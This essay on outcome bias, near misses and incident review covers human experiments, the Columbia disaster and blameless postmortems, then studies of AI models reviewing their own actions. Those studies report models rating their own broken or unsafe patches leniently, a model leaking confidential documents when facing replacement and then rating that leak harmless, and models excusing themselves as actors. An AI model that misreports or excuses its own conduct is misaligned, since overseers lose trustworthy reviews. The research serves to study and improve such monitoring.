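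The medical experiments described so far compare good outcomes with bad ones, or severe injuries with mild ones, so they leave open whether good outcomes raise ratings or bad ones lower them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* added a version with no outcome. Its 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, had on average almost 14 years of clinical experience. In three of four cases, they rated the care lower after a bad outcome than after either a good outcome or none, so bad outcomes did lower the ratings in those cases.

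The ending made no detectable difference in the fourth case, about a patient with a headache, which the researchers had written to show excellent care. Perhaps outcomes affect reviewers less when the conduct is plainly good, because reviewers have little to reinterpret, but one case is too few to establish that.

### Ethical judgments

The cases so far concern decisions that might be wise or unwise, but Gino, Moore and Bazerman (2008), in *No harm, no foul*, studied ethically questionable behaviour. In six studies, people condemned the same behaviour more strongly when it happened to end badly, even when chance alone determined the outcome. They also judged it less ethical, blamed the person more and chose harsher punishments even when they had found the behaviour acceptable before learning its consequences. This change of mind makes it harder to claim that the harm merely confirmed an earlier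 judgement.

A related paper, *Nameless + Harmless = Blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010), reported from five laboratory studies that people judged an act more unethical when it led to harm and when they could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, repeated one of the five with a preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025) and did not confirm the original result. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected and held the data for their joint papers, Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he has lost faith in the paper's claims.

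The replication did not test the six studies in *No harm, no foul*, so it doesn't refute them, but it does make the ethical experiments weaker evidence than the medical ones. The card experiment and the preregistered replication are enough on their own to support the claim that results distort judgments of a decision's quality.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Telling people to judge the thinking rather than the result is the simplest remedy, but it is not sufficient. Baron and Hershey's participants were given that instruction and still showed the bias. Fischhoff's participants were also influenced by the outcome when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. These experiments had no comparison group without the instruction, so they can't show whether it helped a little. Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding the problem does not eliminate it, and suggest re-analysing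 a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time.

Showing reviewers both outcomes seems to help more. For the physician's bypass decision, the gap was 0.90 points when the same students rated both versions and 1.36 points in the replication, where each person saw only one. For the patient's decision, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.86. The two samples differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But Baron and Hershey expected that having the same students rate both versions would shrink the effect, because people may remember how they rated a similar case.

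Part of the improvement may therefore come from participants trying to be consistent. Someone who rates a decision poorly because the patient died, then repeats that rating for the version in which the patient lived, shows no gap between the two, but the first rating is still biased. Seeing both outcomes also doesn't always remove the gap. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, 46 people rated parents' decisions with both good and bad endings, and the bias was still large (*d* = 1.69). This figure is the average gap divided by the spread of participants' individual gaps, so it isn't comparable with the replication's 1.10. It is still clear evidence that people can see both endings and rate the same decision differently.

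Gino and colleagues report that a rational, analytic mindset can override the intuitive reaction to harm. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* summarises a 2016 paper by Ovul Sezer, Ting Zhang, Gino and Bazerman, *Overcoming the outcome bias*, as finding that drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation reduced the bias. According to the authors' statement on Many Co-Authors, Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data for the 2016 paper, and Gino had no part in collecting it.

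Organisations can also change what reviewers or decision makers have to answer for. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared two kinds of accountability in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). Some participants expected to justify how they had reached their probability estimates, while others expected to be evaluated on how accurate the estimates were. Accountability for procedure improved calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely, but accountability for accuracy did not.

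*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concludes that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a particular kind of audience. That audience is well informed, cares about both accuracy and process, and has views that are unknown to the person explaining. People who learn this only after committing to a position tend to defend it. This supports telling reviewers at the start that they must justify their reasoning. But Siegel-Jacobs and Yates measured the quality of people's own estimates, not their verdicts on someone else's decision, so their experiment is only indirect evidence that process accountability reduces outcome bias.

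Withholding the result has more direct support. In three of the four cases in the emergency-care experiment, doctors who read a bad ending rated the care lower than doctors who read no ending. This remedy works only if reviewers judge the decision before they learn the result, but in many organisations a bad result prompts the review.

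## Near misses in hazardous industries and how organisations read them

An organisation that starts a review only when something goes wrong will overlook most of its unsound conduct. Reviewing near misses can catch some of it, because they expose a hazard before it does damage. But a near miss also ends well, so people can take it as proof that the system is safe.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data on aircraft moving on the ground at four US airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but at each airport some came within three seconds of a possible collision. These figures could be read as evidence of safety or as a warning.

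| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Close calls | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, the risk analysts whose work the article reports, ask whether Atlanta is more likely to have a collision in future or is just better at handling aircraft close together. The article says that close calls were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by its own counts they were about 11% less frequent per interaction. One fewer event at Minneapolis would reverse that order. The counts also don't show whether skill or luck kept the aircraft apart.

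### Managers who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people tend to interpret near misses. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe the scenario in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in Harvard Business Review. The manager, Chris, is in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he skips both a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw.

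In the success version, the spacecraft works normally. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the sun happens to be aligned with the spacecraft so that it can keep sending data. In the failure version, the same problem occurs, but the alignment is unfavourable and the spacecraft is lost.

Participants rated Chris similarly after the near miss and after the success, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those after the failure. The difference between the near-miss and failure ratings is pure outcome bias, since Chris took the same shortcuts in both versions and only the position of the sun changed.

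The similar ratings after success and near miss are harder to interpret. A reviewer who looked only at conduct would give Chris about the same low mark in all three versions, so equal marks for success and near miss are not in themselves a mistake. But readers of the near-miss version had learned that the flaw was real and that an investigation might have found it, which should have made them take the skipped investigation more seriously. Apparently it didn't. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost opportunity for both the manager and the organisation to learn.

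Their second set of studies looked at what people do after a near miss. Students operated a simulated Mars rover, and their payoffs depended on how they ran it. According to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, everyone in one experiment saw the same failure data, but only the near-miss group saw a final paragraph about earlier near misses. The 2011 article reports that a severe sandstorm was likely and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Three quarters of the students who had read that the rover came through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

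Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish statistical risk, which people calculate, from felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems to them. They argue that a near miss lowers felt risk without necessarily changing the statistical risk. If so, a reviewer can write down the correct figure and still feel comfortable with the risk.

More charitably, participants may have repeated the 40% figure while privately doubting it, because surviving several storms is some evidence that the rover is tougher than the figure implies. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that it did not explain their results well. It is hard to rule out completely, though, because an experimenter can record only the probability that people state.

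### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, with "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. They found that people who took the resilient view underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions, while the vulnerable view countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

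People can read the same near miss as evidence of safety or of danger. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a house that escapes a mudslide because of a random pattern of trees. The owner might conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown differently. After the backup folder was deleted without a check, a team could say that a second copy of its files had existed all along, or that nobody had known whether one existed.

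A later experiment included a group with no history of near misses. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than either those who had read about one with obvious damage or those who had read about none. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which accounted for part of its effect on their decisions, but it didn't change their appetite for risk. A near miss with obvious damage therefore seems to prevent false reassurance, but these comparisons don't establish that it makes people more careful than having no near miss at all.

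Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports research in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes.

Most of this evidence comes from studies in which people imagined a hazard, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Some residents of South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again.

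Some near misses are evidence of resilience rather than narrow escapes. If a permission rule blocks a dangerous command, for example, the safeguard worked, although someone should still ask why the agent tried the command. A review should therefore identify what prevented the harm and whether anyone had put it there for that purpose.

### How much a clean record proves

People who are reassured by a near miss often have a longer record of good results as well, and they can overrate that record too. If a practice causes harm in 2% of its uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of 50 uses without harm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

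If 20 teams each use the practice 50 times, it will cause about 20 harmful events in total, but about seven teams will have none, by luck. Those teams will probably be the ones that recommend the practice.

A clean record is still some evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks a practice is equally likely to cause harm in 2% of uses or in only 0.1%. The chance of fifty uses without harm is 36% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower, so after such a record the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to about 72%. That leaves about a 28% chance that the practice causes harm in 2% of uses. At that rate, it would take 149 uses for the chance of a clean record to fall below 5%.

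Near misses can reveal a danger much sooner than harm does. Suppose that harm requires both a hazard and bad luck. If the hazard arises in 20% of uses and luck prevents harm in nine out of ten of those, the harm rate is 2%. A team with 50 harmless uses will have met the hazard about nine times on average. Over 50 uses, a team that records every occurrence of the hazard has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding nothing, compared with 36% for a team that records only harm.

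Nine near misses without an accident are weak evidence that a hazard rarely causes harm. Even if the hazard caused harm one time in ten, nine occurrences in a row would pass harmlessly 39% of the time, so a team that took them as proof of safety might only have been lucky.

### Columbia and normalised deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation came to accept such luck as normal before the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they and their managers reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people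 gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. In her account, nobody had to break a rule, because the group kept changing its idea of what was acceptable.

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had images, even though the design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem to handle between flights. In October 2002, a large piece struck a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and the next shuttle flew before they had resolved the problem.

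The space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. *Mission out of Control* (2024), a set of slides about the accident, gives a timeline of the following week. On January 21 the engineer Rodney Rocha requested images of the shuttle in orbit because he was worried about damage. The next day the chair of the mission management team cancelled a request to the US Air Force for such images, reasoning that nobody could do anything about any damage they found. On January 23 mission control told the crew by email that the foam strike was no cause for concern. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

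Columbia was lost on the shuttle programme's 113th flight. Even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, the programme would have had about a one in three chance of flying 110 times without such a loss. The record of safe landings was therefore compatible with a very dangerous fault.

Hindsight could have made the foam look more threatening to the board than it did at the time, but part of the board's criticism rests on information available when managers made their decisions. The design requirement, the record of foam loss and the strike on Atlantis all preceded the launch, and managers could have sought images from orbit. The assumption that nothing could be done was also doubtful. A NASA analysis for the board found that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight.

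The board traced the organisational causes to the shuttle programme's "history and culture" (quoted in NASA, 2006). Engineers Ireland, a professional body, uses Columbia to illustrate both normalised deviance and outcome bias. Outcome bias can lead a reviewer to approve a decision that succeeded by luck, and each approval can make the next departure from the standard seem more normal.

Normalised deviance also occurs in commercial aviation. Georgetown University cites Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. The aircraft ran off the end of a short runway, crashed through a fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

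NASA has since treated a mission without injuries as a serious failure. In 2024, several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station, but it docked safely and both astronauts were unharmed. Slashdot's *NASA Chief Classifies Starliner Flight As 'Type A' Mishap* reports that the agency later placed the flight in its most serious mishap category. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware.

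### Confidential reports and blameless reviews

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if someone tells it what happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

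NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database or issuing alerts. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

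Software companies use a related practice after outages called the blameless postmortem, a written review of an incident's causes that does not accuse any person or team. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) argues that people who fear punishment will not report problems, and that reviewers should assume everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

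That assumption may help people speak openly, but it is a poor basis for judging conduct because it presupposes the answer. A reviewer can avoid blaming anyone and still record that someone skipped an available check. It is then useful to ask why the check was so easy to skip.

Google's book includes a fictional postmortem about a search service for Shakespeare's works. After a new sonnet is discovered, users flood the service and it goes down for 66 minutes. Under the heading "Where we got lucky", the postmortem lists that a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the new sonnet available and that the server logs contained details pointing to the cause of the crash. Without that heading, a reader might assume that the team had planned for both.

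However, the heading helps only when someone writes a postmortem. Google's suggested triggers include visible downtime, data loss and a slow recovery, although any team with a stake in an event can ask for a review. An unchecked action that does no damage may meet none of these conditions.

### Whether these practices reduce harm

Some of the best evidence that organisations can learn from near misses comes from airlines. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's summary, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that was already known to have caused accidents. They may have missed the lessons of other near misses, including those of kinds not yet known to cause accidents.

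This was not an experiment, so other differences between airlines or periods may explain some of the improvement. It is also hard to tell how much confidential reporting contributed to the general decline in aviation accidents since it began, because airlines adopted better engines, collision-avoidance systems and terrain-warning systems over the same decades.

Controlled studies of reviews have mostly measured performance rather than accidents. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found in a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi reported in 2005 that soldiers who reviewed both their successes and failures after navigation exercises improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. This result supports reviewing work that ended well, but it doesn't show how many accidents such reviews prevent.

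Experiments also suggest that organisations can change how people see near misses. In three studies, subtle reminders about accountability, the importance of a project and the need to avoid risk led MBA students, NASA managers and NASA contractors to examine near misses more critically. The studies measured judgments, so they do not show whether the effect lasts in daily work or prevents harm.

The case for blameless postmortems rests mainly on experience and on the plausible argument that fear discourages honesty. Companies that adopt them often improve their monitoring, testing and staffing as well, so it is hard to tell how much the postmortems themselves help. A convincing test would compare similar teams with and without the blameless rule, and count later outages rather than the number of postmortems they write.

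### What near-miss counts can measure

Critics object that a count of near misses depends on people's willingness to report them. Amy Edmondson found in a 1996 study of hospital units that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, and concluded that their members were probably more willing to discuss mistakes. A manager who rewarded teams for low counts could therefore be rewarding them for not reporting errors. Public reports of AI incidents also depend on someone noticing an event and choosing to disclose it.

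Willingness to report also varies with the kind of near miss. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung and colleagues (2021) studied reporting in radiation oncology. They found that psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can speak up without being punished, mattered more for reporting when a near miss had come closer to causing harm. In a team without it, the most serious near misses may therefore be the most likely to go unreported.

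Individual near-miss reports can be useful even when the totals are unreliable. NASA warns that its voluntary aviation reports can't establish how common a problem is. But a single report can reveal a confusing approach chart, and the airline can correct the chart without knowing how many other pilots have misread it.

The other main criticism is that near misses may not predict serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often inferred that reducing small events would reduce disasters in proportion. The oil rig Deepwater Horizon is a well-known counterexample. On the day in April 2010 when it exploded and killed 11 workers, executives were visiting partly to recognise its seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

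A low number of minor injuries may show that a crew avoids falls and handles tools carefully, but it is weak evidence that the crew can control a high-pressure well. Defenders of near-miss reporting reply that organisations should track events that share causes with the accident they fear. In a 2004 study of British railways, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf found qualified support for the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causes. They also argued that critics had confused this idea with Heinrich's fixed ratio, which could be wrong even if the causes are the same.

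Four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew of another rig owned by the same company, Transocean, narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea. The US commission on the disaster found that Transocean had prepared a presentation and an advisory about the near miss, but that neither reached Deepwater Horizon's crew.

Such examples may be less persuasive than they look, because investigators search for earlier near misses after a disaster and usually find some. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, US investigators examined earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there. They found 85 between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the two came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. ThinkReliability, a company that sells training in incident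 investigation, says that years of near misses foreshadowed the collision.

Measuring how well such encounters predict collisions would also require counting them at airports that had no collision. But the authorities could have seen a problem without a reliable forecast, by comparing the distances with the separation the routes were supposed to provide and asking what would keep the aircraft apart if a pilot made a small mistake.

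Automatic records can also reduce reliance on voluntary reports. Many airlines analyse flight-recorder data from routine flights to find unsafe approaches, including those that ended in a normal landing and that no pilot reported. AI agents' traces allow a similar search if someone reads the traces from successful runs as well as failed ones.

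## Experiments on AI models judging their own actions

People don't have time to read the trace of every run that ended well, so the reviewer will often be an AI model, and sometimes the same model that did the work. The model's judgment may be influenced by knowing how the run ended and by having taken the action itself. Researchers have mostly tested these two influences in separate experiments.

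### Models that know the ending

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated a hindsight experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń with four 2023 models: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. In the experiment's story, someone takes a risk that ends either harmlessly or badly. Each model first estimated how likely the bad ending was. The experimenters then showed the model its estimate, revealed the ending, and asked how probable the harm had been, how much reason the person had to think it wouldn't happen, how reckless and how negligent the person was, and how much blame and punishment they deserved.

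GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 answered all six questions differently depending on the ending, with effect sizes between 1.43 and 5.97, compared with a maximum of 0.83 among people. Part of this difference comes from how effect size is calculated. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap in ratings would give a model nearly twice the effect size. Gemini Pro changed only its two probability answers, but just 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

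Before they knew the ending, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave similar estimates of the odds in both versions of the story. Writing down those estimates first, and seeing them when they answered again, did not stop the ending from affecting their new estimates. Some change is reasonable, since one accident is weak evidence that accidents of that kind are common.

In a second test, the models saw both endings before rating either, which seems to reduce the bias in people. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between endings, though it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. It also put the probability at 50% in every valid answer, which looks more like a stock reply than an estimate. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but its effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2,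 every effect except one grew. A method that reduces the bias in people can therefore increase it in a model, although these four models are too old to show how current ones would react.

More recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can cut off a patient's record at any date. Nakayashiki cites Matsuura and colleagues' *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026) as showing that models' judgments shift when they see a patient's complete timeline. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes how clinical AI systems given the complete record rely on evidence that was not yet available at the time of the decision. The paper counts only explicit reliance, so its figure is a lower bound. An agent reviewing its own incident is in a similar position because its context contains both the decision and the later message announcing the failure.

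Removing the outcome from the record may not be enough, because the model's training data may include it. For example, a model told that it is September 2008 and asked for trading ideas can still draw on training data about the following months. *HindsightBench* (2026) audits 15 models from seven vendors for this problem. The training data is unlikely to include a company's private incident but may include a widely reported one.

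Nakayashiki recently tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, varying only the result of an agent's decision. The test measured which tool a model would choose next after reading a lesson about the run, so no model had to grade the decision.

### Telling a reviewer that something went wrong

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) contains an accidental comparison that comes closer to an incident review. Arslan simulated a supply chain of six agents, each of which completed one step and filed a report. Only some runs contained a defect. A separate model, acting as auditor, read the reports and tried to identify where the defect had entered.

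In an early version, the auditor's instructions stated that someone had introduced a defect. In runs where no defect existed and no agent had reported one, the auditor accepted this false premise 62.3% of the time for one set of agents and 83.3% for the other. Arslan then rewrote the instructions to state that a defect might or might not exist, and the auditor made no allegation in any of 7,996 runs of the same kind. In runs that did contain a defect, the neutral wording raised the auditor's accuracy from 26.0% to 38.2% for one set of agents and made no difference for the other.

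Arslan treats the early figures as the result of models following a misleading prompt and draws no conclusion from them. They are still a warning to anyone who writes prompts for incident reviews, because a reviewer told to "find the mistake" may report one even if the agent made none.

Giving the reviewer access to the system doesn't necessarily solve this. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from an earlier screening. Although it had already found evidence that contradicted the note, it deferred to the supposed expert, scored the run at 0.70 and failed it. The other judge gave 0.99. A single case can't show how often this happens.

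Models don't always become harsher after a failure. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three open models to explain people's successes and failures by effort, ability, task difficulty or luck. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to difficulty or luck, although the smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, favoured difficulty or luck for both. A reviewer with that tendency would give too much credit for a lucky success, as outcome bias predicts, but would judge a failure too leniently. The experiment tested for bias between social groups, and none of the models was explaining its own work.

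### The same action in the model's own turn

To isolate the effect of authorship, Khullar and colleagues kept an action fixed and changed where it appeared in a conversation. Suppose a model has written a patch, a code change meant to fix a bug. In the baseline condition, the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, and the model rates it. In the "previous turn" condition, the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

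The researchers also varied who had really produced the action. A patch written by another model could appear as the judging model's own reply. This separates the effect of the conversation's format from the effect of a model judging its own work.

They tested several kinds of work:

- For correctness, models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated the patches without seeing any test results. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and ran the official tests to find out which patches worked.
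- For security, they planted comments in the code that posed as notes from its maintainers and invited unsafe changes. They kept only the patches that followed this bad advice.
- For computer use, models rated the risk of actions in 200 scenarios involving phishing emails, fake support messages and genuine system notices. In a further simulation, an assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents by email.

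Khullar and colleagues count ten models but list eleven. The models all date from 2024 or 2025 and range from small ones, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main measure for correctness was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always rates the working patch higher scores 1.

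| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| The model's own previous turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The AUROC fell because, when rating its own patches, the model raised the scores of broken ones, which a review most needs to catch, more than those of working ones. Adding one point to every score would not have lowered the AUROC, because the patches would have stayed in the same order.

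These three figures appear to come from a single reviewing model, not an average over the whole group. The paper names that model as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in every model they studied, but not in every combination of model and task.

In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

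The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model had written the patches, even if the patches appeared as the reviewer's own replies. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on a fixed set of patches it didn't write could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no such bias. In the computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted even though the reviewing model had not produced the actions.

### Why a new session may help

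Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. The ratings seem to depend on whether the model's own output comes before the question in the conversation.

That is encouraging for self-review in a new session, where the software can put the old trace into a user's message. The model can then be told that the run was its own and still show little of the leniency. Asking "was that safe?" at the end of the original session takes less computation, because the system can reuse its earlier processing, but Khullar and colleagues found the bias in that arrangement.

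The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated code and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, and they tentatively suggest this was because the conversation became less like one the model had produced itself. They don't know what causes the bias, but they raise the possibility that training models to behave as coherent agents discourages them from contradicting what they have just done.

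The experiments used short conversations. A real incident may follow hundreds of steps, and the software may have replaced the early ones with a summary, so the same numbers may not hold. A new session is also much less useful if the reviewer gets too little to read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge limited to the request and the final reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step.

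### Who gets the blame for an ambiguous failure

A reviewer may also have to decide whether the agent or something outside its control caused a failure. In psychology, "actor-observer asymmetry" is a tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their faults. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether AI models do the same.

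GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failures with no clear culprit. In one kind of case, a program times out, and the cause could be a slow server or a time limit that someone set too low. Half the accounts involve a user and an agent, and the other half involve a planning agent and an agent that carries out the plan. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor. Only the instructions about its role changed. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent, and an external one.

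The paper reports how the pairs of verdicts combined, which also gives the share of cases in which each role blamed the agent:

| Model | User and agent: blames the agent, as actor / as auditor | Verdict changed | Two agents: blames the agent, as actor / as auditor | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% / 99% | 6% | 45% / 65% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 73% / 94% | 23% | 43% / 56% | 33% |
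| GPT-5 Mini | 80% / 96% | 18% | 37% / 55% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% / 96% | 15% | 39% / 62% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% / 80% | 33% | 35% / 61% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% / 92% | 21% | 32% / 53% | 29% |

Every model blamed the agent less often when the model itself played the agent. Some verdicts probably changed at random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time, but random changes should go about equally in both directions. In the user-and-agent cases, 22 of GPT-5's 23 changed verdicts excused the agent when GPT-5 played it and blamed the agent when GPT-5 was the auditor. In the two-agent cases, the split was 23 to 10, so more of those changes could be random.

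The table also shows that GPT-5.1, in the actor's role, blamed itself in 95 of 100 cases when the alternative was to blame a user, even though the researchers had designed the cases to be ambiguous. When it could blame another agent instead, it blamed itself in 45. The two sets of cases differ in other ways, but the gap looks more like deference to users than general strictness. Li and colleagues likewise describe the untrained models as tending to side with the user.

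Nakayashiki also cites a 2025 paper by Kumaran and colleagues as finding that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts their own earlier answer. A user's complaint may therefore make an agent's retrospective too harsh on the agent, the opposite of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. This deference is another reason to distrust an agent's apology to an upset user.

The role made a large difference here, which is puzzling because Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had little effect. None of the models had carried out the runs it judged, so only the instructions made it an actor. One likely reason for the discrepancy is the task. A patch either fixes the bug or doesn't, while these cases force a choice between two plausible culprits, so the role can more easily affect the judgment. Playing a role may also lead a model to argue for that side.

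### Training a model to give the same verdict in both roles

The ambiguous cases have no correct answer, so they can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its two verdicts is wrong. For training, Li and colleagues used tasks in which they could establish the cause of a failure. One component retrieved evidence, and an agent used it to answer a question about a financial report or to write a database query. The cause was external if the evidence lacked something necessary, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was still wrong.

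GPT-5.1 wrote examples of three-step reasoning. For each question, it wrote one example in the role of a defensive agent and another in the role of a critical reviewer. The first step gives the reaction that the role suggests, such as an agent's complaint that it lacked information. The second checks that reaction against the evidence, and the third reaches a verdict. Both examples had to end with the same verdict. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, naming the right cause and answering the original question correctly. They call the trained model ReTAS.

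In the next table, a "self-excusing change" means that the model blamed an outside cause as actor and the agent as reviewer.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Financial questions: correct cause | Self-excusing changes | Database queries: correct cause | Self-excusing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Given the three steps as instructions | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
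| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The three-step instructions helped without any training, and training helped more. When training left out the reward for naming the right cause, self-excusing changes on the financial questions rose from 5.4% to 16.8%, even though the model was still rewarded for correct answers. Adding an opposing reviewer without the three steps helped less reliably. GLM-4.6, a larger model, identified the cause in 43.7% of the financial cases on its own and in 43.1% with both roles.

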